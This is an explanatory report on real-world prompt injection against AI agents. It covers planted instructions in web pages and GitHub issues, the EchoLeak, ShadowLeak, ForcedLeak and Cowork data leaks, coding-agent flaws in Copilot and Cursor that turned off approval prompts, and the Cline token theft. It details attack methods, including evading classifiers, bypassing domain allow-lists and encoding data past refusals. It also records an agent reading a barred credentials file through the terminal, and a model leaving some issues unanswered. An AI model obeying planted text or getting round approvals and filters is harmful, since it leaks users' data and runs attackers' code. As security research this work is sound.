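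Gemini CLI had four attacks, the most of any project. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the latest of the four attacks was number 28,901. Even if the study had covered the project's whole history, that would be about one attack in 7,200 items. The complete crawl, which also covers only issues and pull requests, contained 32 attacks in 95 million items, or about one in three million. By this rough measure, attacks were about 400 times as common in Gemini CLI as average. Gemini CLI is the most extreme case, but an agent that read every new issue there would have received four attacks between March and August 2026.

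On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the item containing the attack. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but agents can still read closed issues.

README files, which a project's own maintainers write, were much safer. Nakibly and Babo found attacks in only four READMEs among those of two million popular repositories. Two contained the same text instructing visiting agents to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other two shared a text instructing coding agents to download and run a whole training process without asking the user to confirm.

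### How often models obeyed

Khodayari's team picked 100 different planted texts from their collection and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the server's raw response, and a structured snapshot of the displayed page. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%.

Small models (eight billion parameters or fewer) reading plain text had the highest rate, 8%. Across all 13 models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% each for HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% for raw responses. Khodayari's team suggest that code shows where text has been hidden, whereas in plain text a hidden line looks like any other sentence on the page.

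But the low rates for code don't all show that the model resisted the instructions. About a quarter of the trials with raw responses and a fifth of those with HTML ended in an error because the page was too long for the model. Only the raw responses included HTTP headers, so the model presumably never saw instructions planted in the headers when it received the page in one of the other three forms. In six trials, the model pointed out the planted instruction but obeyed it anyway.

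Nakibly and Babo tested models under conditions closer to how agents work in practice. They gave each of the 43 GitHub attacks to five current models, which played the role of the targeted agent and could call a shell and other tools. The tools were fake, so the researchers could record each call without running it. They then repeated every run with the HTML comments removed, to check that the hidden text had caused the model's actions.

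| Model | Attacks followed, of 43 | Runs with no answer | Runs in which the model pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Luna was the smallest and fastest of the five models. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. None of the five followed the instruction in the Gemini CLI issue. Luna's 19% is a concern because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

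The zeros are encouraging but don't prove that the models are immune, because each model faced each attack only once and eleven of the attacks used the same bait. A model that follows a few percent of such instructions could easily score zero. Refusing to answer is also a problem because it leaves the issue unlabeled, and Opus gave no answer in six runs even after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

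With the HTML comments removed, no model carried out any of the attacks. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent already strips such comments from what it reads. Stripping them also disables the hidden messages that projects write for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text only if an outsider wrote it.

Neither experiment shows what a well-prepared attacker could achieve. Most of the planted text on the web is a fixed line that its author may never have tried on a model. Zenity's researchers, by contrast, revised their calendar invitation until Comet reliably followed the instructions in it.

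### What the searches miss

All of these counts are lower bounds. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, which excludes most social media, and Google has left social media for a separate study. None of the searches covered private mail, calendars or shared documents, so they would have missed the email in EchoLeak and the invitation in Zenity's attack. A website can also show planted text only to a particular company's agent, in which case the archive stores a page without that text.

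Khodayari's team and Google could find only text that resembled the phrases they searched for. One of the GitHub attacks asked a coding agent to add a game command that secretly awarded a million points to the person who requested it. The text reads like an ordinary feature request and doesn't mention ignoring instructions. Nakibly and Babo caught it because it was hidden, but their method misses anything in plain view, including issue titles and the visible part of a bug report. It could therefore miss many attacks, since visible text was the most common way to plant instructions in Unit 42's data.

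A targeted attack adds very little to a count of planted instructions, because an attacker who wants one company's credentials needs only one copy, placed where that company's agent will read it. Planted instructions can be far more common where many people expect a model to read their text and have a reason to influence it.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined about 200,000 real resumes from the recruiting company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1%, or 10,000 per million, which is about a thousand times the rate on the web. The two rates measure somewhat different things, because more than 90% of the resume injections contained no explicit instruction, and a search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would have missed nearly all of those.

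## Assistants that leak the mail, documents and files they can read

Anyone who can email an employee may be able to steal a company's internal documents. If the employee's AI assistant later reads the email together with the company's files, it may follow instructions in the email and send part of the files to the attacker. Between May 2025 and January 2026, security researchers demonstrated leaks of this kind in products from Microsoft, GitHub, OpenAI, Salesforce, Google and Anthropic.

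### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that let an attacker steal data through an agent that has all of them:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

Zenity's calendar attack on Comet met all three conditions. The invitation was the untrusted content, the user's local files were the private data, and a web request sent the data out.

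The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of three things: access to private data, exposure to text its user didn't write, or a way to send data out. The logged-out mode in Atlas is an attempt to remove the first. An agent that reads only what its user wrote never receives the attacker's instructions. If an agent can't send data out, a malicious email might still make it print a secret in its answer, but only the user will see it.

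This applies only to data theft. An agent that can't send anything may still follow instructions in a stranger's text to delete files or mislead its user.

For Willison, external communication also includes any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. An image's address can carry stolen data into the attacker's server log, as the web address did in Zenity's attack.

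Willison listed more than a dozen earlier products with such leaks, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. He wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could be sent out. This route is normally the easiest condition to remove, because a mail assistant must read private mail to be useful, and much of that mail comes from outsiders. But a vendor can't block the route for users who combine tools from several sources through MCP servers, because one tool may read private files while another, from a different company, posts to the web.

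### EchoLeak: from an email to the attacker's server

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. For each question, it searches the mail, files and Teams chats that the employee can open and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The mail it searches includes messages from outsiders, even though they can't ask Copilot questions themselves.

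*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Ravia's team at Aim Security exploited this. Microsoft runs a classifier to catch prompt injections before they reach the model. The team got the email past the classifier by writing the instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioning Copilot or AI.

Copilot also had to find the email. A short message about one topic would probably come up only when the employee asked about that topic, so the team wrote a very long email with sections that looked like guides to onboarding, leave and other personnel matters, and repeated the instructions in each. Such search systems often split long texts into chunks, so the email could match many likely questions. The team didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests it retrieved the email for questions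 on various topics.

The employee then asked Copilot an ordinary question. The prompt now contained the company's internal material along with the attacker's instructions to take the most sensitive information the model could find and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because an email from outside the organization directed the model to data inside it. This is a confused deputy problem, since Copilot was authorized to read the data but the email's author was not.

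Copilot could not send email, so an attacker had to get the data out through its answer. Microsoft removed links to outside sites from answers, but its filter missed a less common notation that puts the address separately from the link text. A link written this way would leak the data if the employee clicked it. The team then used the same notation for an image, which the browser tries to load as soon as it displays the answer.

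The last barrier was the content security policy on Copilot's page, which lists the domains the browser may load images from. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft domains were. The team first found a SharePoint function that would fetch content from any address, but it worked only after the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a similar function in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser requested the "image" from Teams, Teams requested it from the attacker's server, and the secret appeared in that server's log.

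The email also told its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. In *EchoLeak*, an analysis from George Washington University, Reddy and Gujral (2025) note that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image or link.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to install anything. Both companies disclosed the flaw on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the alternative links and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's prompt in some situations. The second measure is stronger because it removes the untrusted content, but Copilot then can't summarize external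 messages such as customer complaints.

### What "zero-click" means

Ravia uses "zero-click" to mean that the employee didn't have to open the email, click a link or approve anything. The employee did have to start the interaction, as Kumar and colleagues point out, by asking Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. Someone who never used Copilot was not exposed.

Ravia writes that, as far as his team knew, no user behavior could have prevented the attack. That is slightly too strong, since staff could have avoided it by not asking Copilot questions, but a company that pays for Copilot is unlikely to tell them to do that. The usual advice about suspicious links and attachments would not have helped.

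Reddy and Gujral's timeline of EchoLeak records no exploitation outside research, although they call it a "real-world" exploit in their title and describe it as the first prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but does not say how Microsoft established this.

### Six leaks compared

EchoLeak and the five other cases in the table follow the same pattern, but the data left by different routes.

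| Case and date of disclosure | Entry point | Data reached | Outbound channel | Fix | Evidence of real victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server, May 2025 | Issue in a public repository | Private repositories | Public pull request | No server patch can resolve it, according to its discoverers | None reported |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Email | Anything in Copilot's prompt | Image request through Teams | Server-side fix, May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
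| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research, September 2025 | Email | Gmail inbox | Web request from OpenAI's servers | Fixed by early August 2025 | None reported |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Public form for sales inquiries | Customer records | Image request to a lapsed domain | Restriction on output addresses, September 2025 | None reported |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Web page | Code and credentials | Request by a browser agent | None at disclosure, only a warning to users | None reported |
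| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Uploaded document | Files in a connected folder | Upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | Updates to the virtual machine under way in January 2026 | None reported |

All six were demonstrations only.

### Images in the answer

ForcedLeak used almost the same channel as EchoLeak against Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies have a website form where potential customers leave their details, and Salesforce stores each submission as a "lead". The attacker submits this form with instructions in it, which take effect only when an employee asks the agent about that lead.

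Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, reproduces the planted text. The text contains questions about how many leads there are, what color red and yellow make, and what the leads' email addresses are. It ends with a request for a preview image whose URL includes the answer to the question about email addresses.

Salesforce also had a list of domains from which the page could load images. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, the list included expired domains. Anyone who registered one of them could receive the page's image requests. Researchers at Noma Security reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce deployed its fix on September 8. Salesforce re-secured the expired domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), stopped its agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list.

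### Web requests by the agent

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail account. Radware's *ShadowLeak* shows how one email could make it leak the user's inbox.

The email looked like a follow-up on a company restructuring. It instructed the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and submit them to a "compliance" site, which was the attacker's server. An attacker could hide these instructions with tiny or white text. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail, the agent read the email and opened a URL on the attacker's server that contained the employee's details.

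This took Radware several attempts. The agent refused a plain request to send personal data to an outside address, and it refused again when the researchers made the request look like the user's own. In other runs it searched for the suspicious address online without opening it. The researchers could see parts of the agent's reasoning, which helped them adjust the email. They eventually told the agent to encode the details before sending them, supposedly for security. Radware believes this worked because the layer that handled outgoing requests received only a harmless-looking string. The final version succeeded in every test, though Radware does not say how many it ran.

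EchoLeak's image request came from the employee's browser, where a company can monitor traffic. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the company's network controls could not detect it and nothing appeared on the user's screen. OpenAI restricted the addresses of images ChatGPT would display, but Radware observed no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it by early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on September 3. Radware also calls this attack zero-click, although the user must start the research task.

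Google's Antigravity, a code editor with built-in agents, leaked credentials through a browser the agent controlled. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a case in which a user gives the agent a link to an online guide for connecting an Oracle product to their software. Halfway down, the page contains a description of a fictitious tool in one-point type, with instructions for the agent to submit code and credentials to it.

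The project kept its credentials in a file that Antigravity's default settings barred the agent from reading. The setting blocked the agent's file-reading tool but not the terminal, so Gemini, the model behind the agent, printed the file there. It then added the credentials to a web address and had a second agent open that address in a browser. Antigravity's default list of permitted sites for this browser included a public service that lets anyone create an address and see every request sent to it.

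PromptArmor used the recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask for approval. The attack also required the browser tools to be on, but PromptArmor says it found three other leaks that worked without them. It did not report the problem to Google privately, because Antigravity already warned new users that such leaks were possible. PromptArmor considers that warning inadequate for a product that encourages users to run several agents in the background. That criticism seems right, because users can't act on a warning to watch their agents if they aren't watching them.

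### Posts and uploads to services the user already uses

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who connects Claude to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server. The user has a public repository, where anyone can file an issue, and several private ones. An attacker files an issue that asks for more information about the project's author. When the user asks Claude to look at the open issues, the agent reads the private repositories and writes what it finds into a pull request on the public one. The data leaks without being sent to a suspicious address.

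The researchers used a demonstration account with invented personal details. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the account holder's plan to move to South America and his salary. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's newest models. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose to allow all calls.

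Invariant says GitHub cannot fix the problem with a patch to its server because every tool worked as intended. Programmers routinely read issues, read private code and open pull requests. Invariant recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs, or allowing it to use just one per session. Either rule would stop this attack by separating the public issue from the private data. The one-repository rule would also prevent legitimate work that spans several repositories, and Invariant, which sells software to enforce such rules, says little about that drawback.

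Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can contact very few outside domains. One of them is Anthropic's own programming interface, which customers can use to upload files to their accounts. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release, shows how an attacker can use this interface to steal files.

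The victim connects a folder of real estate documents to Cowork and uploads a Word file disguised as a skill, with instructions hidden in tiny white text. When the victim asks Cowork to analyze the folder with the skill, the instructions make it upload the largest file it can find to the attacker's Anthropic account, using the attacker's key. In the test, that file was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers, and Cowork uploaded it without asking for approval. The model was Claude Haiku, but the larger Opus 4.5 leaked data the same way in a separate test with a different document.

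Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described this route in October 2025, for the part of Claude's chat product that runs code. Johann Rehberger, who found it, reported it to Anthropic on October 25, and the report was closed within an hour as out of scope. Five days later, Anthropic said this had been a mistake and that such leaks were in scope. PromptArmor found the route still open in January. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* then reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access. The update could limit what a hijacked agent can reach, but it would not by itself close the upload route.

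### Why lists of trusted domains failed

Copilot, Agentforce, Antigravity and Cowork all limited which domains a request could go to, and in each case the attacker found an allowed domain they could use. In January 2026, Willison described another such case at the email company Superhuman, which allowed images from the Google domain that hosts documents. Google Forms is on the same domain and stores data sent in a request, so an attacker could collect stolen data in a form.

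An allow-list of this type checks only the domain name. On a large shared service, the attacker can be another customer, as with Anthropic's upload interface. A trusted service may also pass a request on to any address the request contains, as Teams did. The list can also become outdated, as Salesforce's did when a domain expired. Copilot's list had more than two dozen entries, and several covered every subdomain of a service. To be sure the list was safe, Microsoft would have had to know what every function on all of those domains could do with a request.

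The lists still helped. Without one, EchoLeak would have needed no detour through Teams, and an attacker using ShadowLeak could send the data to any server. But closing some of the gaps requires checking more than the domain name. Rehberger suggests letting Claude's sandbox contact only the logged-in user's account, which would block an upload with someone else's key even if the model followed the attacker's instructions. He also suspects that other domains on Anthropic's list, which exists mainly so that Claude can install software packages, would allow similar leaks.

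### Why there are no known victims

Researchers, who try to find flaws before attackers do, found all six leaks. In the registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues, only 2 of the 199 cases that became public through responsible disclosure involved documented harm. In one, Copilot returned the contents of private repositories, including working credentials, from a cache. In the other, someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorized version of a software package.

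A successful attack could also have gone unnoticed, because EchoLeak's email told Copilot not to mention it and ShadowLeak left no trace in the victim's own network logs.

Attackers may have had easier options. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that attackers prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software to more elaborate attacks on AI models. A malicious package, for example, can take credentials directly, without needing an assistant to send them. That research dates from 2023 and 2024, before most of these assistants existed, so it is weak evidence of what attackers will do now that a single email may be enough. New flaws of this kind continue to appear. Pustozerova and colleagues list two from 2026, ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio (CVE-2026-21520) and Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307).

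## Repository text that makes coding agents run commands

A software project contains text such as documentation, comments and bug reports, much of it written by outsiders. A coding agent reads this text and can also run commands. If an attacker plants text that makes the agent run a command the attacker chose, the attacker has achieved remote code execution, which means running programs on someone else's computer.

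In 2025, researchers showed that attackers could use repository text to make many well-known coding tools run commands. An attack of this kind probably led to an unauthorized release of Cline, a popular coding agent, in February 2026. The release installed an extra program on users' computers.

### From reading to running

In the simplest attack, the attacker plants instructions in the repository for the agent to run a command. Many harnesses show the user the command and wait for approval before running it, so an attentive user can refuse.

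An attacker can sometimes avoid the approval prompt by having the agent write a file instead of running a command. Coding agents edit files constantly, so a harness may let them do so inside the project folder without asking. Some files are configuration files, which other programs read and act on. Such a file may list commands for the editor to run, or state which of the agent's actions need approval. An agent that can change the file can make the computer run a command without requesting one through its shell tool.

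GitHub Copilot and Cursor both had flaws of this kind, which became public in August 2025.

### A setting that turned off Copilot's approval prompts

Copilot's agent mode works inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how the agent could create and change files in the project folder without approval. The agent saved its changes to disk immediately instead of holding them for review.

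VS Code keeps a project's settings in the project's folder, in .vscode/settings.json. One setting, chat.tools.autoApprove, turned off all of Copilot's confirmations, including those for shell commands. The setting was experimental, but it worked in a normal installation of VS Code.

In the demonstration, the planted instructions were in a source code file that a developer was discussing with Copilot. The agent followed them and added the setting, which took effect at once. It then ran a terminal command that opened the computer's calculator, a common stand-in for malware in such tests. Embrace The Red also made Copilot download malware and connect the machine to a remote-control server.

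The attack worked only if a developer used agent mode on material containing the attacker's text and the model followed its instructions. The material could be a source file, a web page, a GitHub issue or the output of an MCP server. Because a careful developer might notice the text in a source file, Embrace The Red also tried writing it in invisible characters. This worked several times, but much less reliably than visible text. Models often refused the invisible text, and VS Code typically marks it with a visible warning.

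Blocking changes to this one setting would not have been enough, because Copilot could also write to a file that defines tasks for the editor to run, and it could add fake MCP servers. Developers who use several agents often keep the configuration files for all of them in the project folder, so a hijacked agent could also loosen the restrictions on another.

### A list of servers that Cursor started automatically

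Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lists its MCP servers in a file called mcp.json. Each entry can contain a command that starts the server. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) reports that Cursor ran that command as soon as a new entry appeared in the file.

Abu's team at Aim Security, which also found EchoLeak, describes an attack on a developer who has connected Cursor to Slack. The attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel. When Cursor fetches the message, it follows the instructions there to "improve" mcp.json by adding an entry with the attacker's command. Cursor presented the change as a suggestion but had already saved it, so the command ran even if the developer rejected the suggestion. In the team's test, the command only created an empty file.

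MITRE's official record of the flaw, *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), describes a narrower problem. The agent needed approval to edit an existing configuration file of this type, but could create one without asking. According to this record, the attack worked only if the project had no mcp.json file yet.

| | GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) | Cursor (CVE-2025-54135) |
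|---|---|---|
| What the agent wrote | A line in the project's settings file | A new entry in mcp.json |
| Effect | Turned off approval prompts, so the agent's next command ran unasked | Started the command in the entry |
| Severity score, out of 10 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Reported to the vendor | June 29, 2025 | July 7, 2025 |
| Fix | Microsoft's August 2025 updates | Version 1.3.9 according to MITRE, 1.3 according to Abu |
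| Known exploitation | None when the record came out | None when the record came out |

The last row comes from assessments that CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, added to the official records. CISA added them within a day of each record's publication, so they are weak evidence about what attackers did later. Microsoft also considered exploitation of the Copilot flaw "less likely", according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025). Both cases count as vulnerabilities with a demonstration.

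MITRE's record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists only versions of Visual Studio 2022 as affected, although Embrace The Red's demonstration used VS Code, a different program. The record could therefore mislead an administrator checking whether VS Code is affected.

Embrace The Red recommends that a human approve an agent's edits before they take effect. The Cursor case shows that an approval prompt is useless if the editor has already saved the change and acted on it. Protecting particular files by name can also fail. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* describes another Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-59944, which became public in October 2025. Cursor's check on sensitive files was case-sensitive, but some file systems are not. On those systems, a name with different capitalization could get past the check and still reach the protected mcp.json. Cursor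 fixed this in version 1.7.

### The same weakness in other coding tools

Ari Marzouk, who seems to have found the Copilot flaw independently, tested coding tools for six months and published the results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for building and testing software.) According to The Hacker News (2025), he found more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which had received CVE numbers. Some let attackers steal data, and others let them run code.

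Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* names ten affected products: GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie, Cline, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. Every tool Marzouk tested was vulnerable. He told The Hacker News he was most surprised that several attack chains worked on all the AI editors he tested.

The attacks combined prompt injection with long-standing editor features. Loading a project's settings automatically is convenient, but it becomes risky once an agent can rewrite those settings at a stranger's request. Several of these products are built on VS Code and share many of its features, so a single attack can work in more than one of them.

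Marzouk's count measures how widespread the weakness was, but not how often attackers used it. "Every tool" covers only the tools he chose, and the flaws differed in what they allowed attackers to do. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the Copilot and Cursor cases to carelessness at two companies.

Better models have only partly prevented these attacks. The Stack reported that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant to his test attacks on Copilot Chat, but could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users need to confirm and watch what the model does.

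Vendors don't always agree that such a flaw needs fixing. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* describes how researchers made the command-line version of Copilot download and run malware after a single user request, without approval. GitHub confirmed the finding but called it a known issue without significant security risk. That response is hard to reconcile with the patch that Microsoft, GitHub's owner, issued for CVE-2025-53773, a flaw that let planted text make Copilot run commands without approval.

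### Agents that anyone can start by opening an issue

An attacker targeting a developer's computer has to wait until the developer asks the agent to do something. In CI, the attacker can often start the agent by opening an issue, and no user is present to notice a strange command. If one attempt fails, the attacker can open another issue.

Nakibly and Babo note that researchers have used repository text to trick agents, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot, into revealing credentials. All three were running in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs.

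Credentials that can publish software are especially valuable because a thief can use them to send an altered version of the product to everyone who installs the next update, rather than attack a single server. Attacks in GitHub issues are rare overall, but one success against a popular project could affect many people outside it.

### How one issue title could expose Cline's publishing tokens

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers had recently celebrated five million installs. Most people use it as an extension to VS Code or a similar editor. The makers also distribute a command-line version, Cline CLI, through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

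On December 21, 2025, Cline's maintainers added a job to their GitHub project that ran Claude on each new issue to analyze it and write a first response. The agent that outsiders could manipulate was this one, not the product that Cline's users ran. The security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found the weakness later that month, and his *Clinejection* (2026) describes how an attack could work.

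Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the job, which inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Claude had permission to use a shell. An attacker could write a title that looked like an error message and instructed Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Because npm packages can include a script that runs during installation, the attacker's code would run before Claude could inspect it.

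Khan tested this step on a copy of the project, and Claude installed the package every time. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's largest at the time, so the weakness was not limited to small models.

Cline had limited the job's access. The job's GitHub token could read the project and write to issues but not change code, and the only secret the job could reach directly was the Claude API key. The publishing tokens were in a different job, which released a test version of Cline every night.

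The two jobs shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub Actions keeps so that jobs do not have to download them again. An attacker could not overwrite cached files, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones once a project's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, and since November 2025 it has done so immediately. An attacker could fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the real files, and put altered files in their place. The nightly job would later load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

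The tokens for the nightly version could also publish the normal one, because the two main extension stores tie a token to the publisher, while npm ties it to a package and Cline used the same npm package for both versions. An attacker could therefore have reached every channel Cline used to publish its VS Code extension and command-line tool by opening one issue.

Most of the method was already public. The Hacker News (2026) linked it to PromptPwnd, earlier research by Aikido Security that described the same mistake in other projects. Khan had also released a tool that automates the cache step.

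### From an unanswered report to an unauthorized release

Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on January 8, messaged the chief executive on January 18 and emailed again on February 7. He received only a ticket number, which appeared to be automated.

Meanwhile, he checked the project's public job logs for signs of an attack. Several nightly jobs had failed between January 31 and February 3 in a way he recognized. A cleanup step had ended without any output, which very rarely happens in legitimate jobs but which his own tool can cause when it malfunctions.

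Khan published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, an extension store. He passed this on to Cline, which replied on February 11 that it had revoked all the old tokens.

According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), staff had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one in place. They then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

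At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later, and revoked the token.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the job that runs Claude on new issues |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the weakness |
| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly jobs fail suspiciously |
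| February 9 | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the job but deletes the wrong npm token |
| February 10 | An anonymous sender claims to hold valid credentials |
| February 11 | Cline says it has revoked all the old tokens |
| February 17 | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 with the exposed token |

### What is known about the theft of the token

Cline and Khan agree that the weakness existed and put the npm token at risk, and that someone used that token to publish the release. Neither identifies an issue that contained the injection or a log showing that Claude followed one. Rizwan says an attacker could inject instructions through the issue title, then discusses the token's use without saying how or when anyone stole it.

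The failed nightly jobs are fairly good evidence that someone had tampered with the cache before Khan published. Khan writes that it is unclear whether this person got in through the issue job, but calls it "the most obvious path". An attacker who could run code in another job on the project's main branch would have had access to the same cache without needing Claude.

The anonymous email suggests that its sender already had the npm token on February 10. Cline believed it had revoked the token, and an outsider without it would have had little reason to know it still worked. The claim about OpenVSX is less certain, since Rizwan says Cline had replaced that token the day before. It is also unknown whether the same person sent the email, altered the cache and published version 2.3.0. Khan presumes that whoever published the release had exploited the weakness he found.

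Some later accounts state this presumption as fact. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" to publish the package. This is the most plausible explanation, because the timing fits and the attack needed only public tools, but there is much stronger evidence that a token was stolen than that an agent was hijacked.

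### What reached Cline's users

The altered release contained the same program as the previous version, byte for byte. The only changes were a new version number and an added installation script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Most of Cline's users use its extensions for VS Code and other editors, and Cline's audit found no unauthorized releases of those extensions.

The package had about 4,000 downloads during the eight hours, according to StepSecurity, a security company cited in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. The number of people affected is unknown, because automated systems also download npm packages and one person may download a package several times.

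Rizwan calls the payload "benign" and writes that nobody accessed or stole user data. OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public database of package vulnerabilities, classifies the release as malicious but describes OpenClaw as non-malicious. Both descriptions are defensible. OpenClaw is a legitimate agent, but installing it on thousands of machines without permission abused the owners' trust, and the same script could have installed something that stole their keys.

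Cline has since removed the agent that handled issues and says any replacement will have read-only access and no shell. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell while it reads strangers' text in CI is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access." Cline also stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials and replaced its permanent npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific job. The last two changes don't depend on how a model behaves, so they would also help against an attacker who got in without an agent.

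The harm at Cline was small, but people outside the company received software that someone had altered. The AI Incident Database lists both them and Cline as harmed. In the Copilot and Cursor demonstrations, by contrast, researchers attacked machines they controlled. Kumar and colleagues record harm to others in only 3 of 86 demonstrations.

Watching an agent more closely would not have protected these users, because any hijacked agent had run in Cline's project, where they could not see it. They installed the package from its usual source, and it had been legitimate until that morning. Khan had advised users on February 9 to stay on a version they knew to be safe. Two days later, Cline told him that its users did not need to do anything.

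## Extensions, packages and skills that arrive already hostile

The altered Cline release was what security engineers call a supply-chain attack. The attacker tampers with a component, and the victims install it themselves.

Such attacks are much older than AI agents. Unlike the injections described so far, they do not have to get past a model that may refuse, because the hostile component is already on the computer or among the agent's tools, with whatever permissions the user gave it. If the component sends the agent a prompt, the prompt arrives as the user's own request, so training a model to distrust web pages and emails does not help.

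Attackers distributed hostile extensions, packages or skills in four well-known cases between July 2025 and early 2026. The agent's role varied considerably, and in some cases an ordinary program could have done the same damage.

### A destructive prompt in Amazon Q's official release

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, with a VS Code extension and a command-line tool. In July 2025, an attacker inserted code into version 1.84.0 of the extension. The code contained a prompt instructing the command-line tool to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

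AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the attacker used a GitHub token in AWS's build configuration to add the code to the extension's public GitHub project. The token had broader permissions than it should have had. The next release included the code automatically.

AWS reported that a programming mistake by the attacker had prevented any harm to customers. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error stopped it from calling the command-line tool, so the agent never received the prompt. AWS reached its conclusion by inspecting the code, which is better evidence than a lack of complaints because every copy of the release had the same error. AWS mentions no safeguard that would have stopped a working version.

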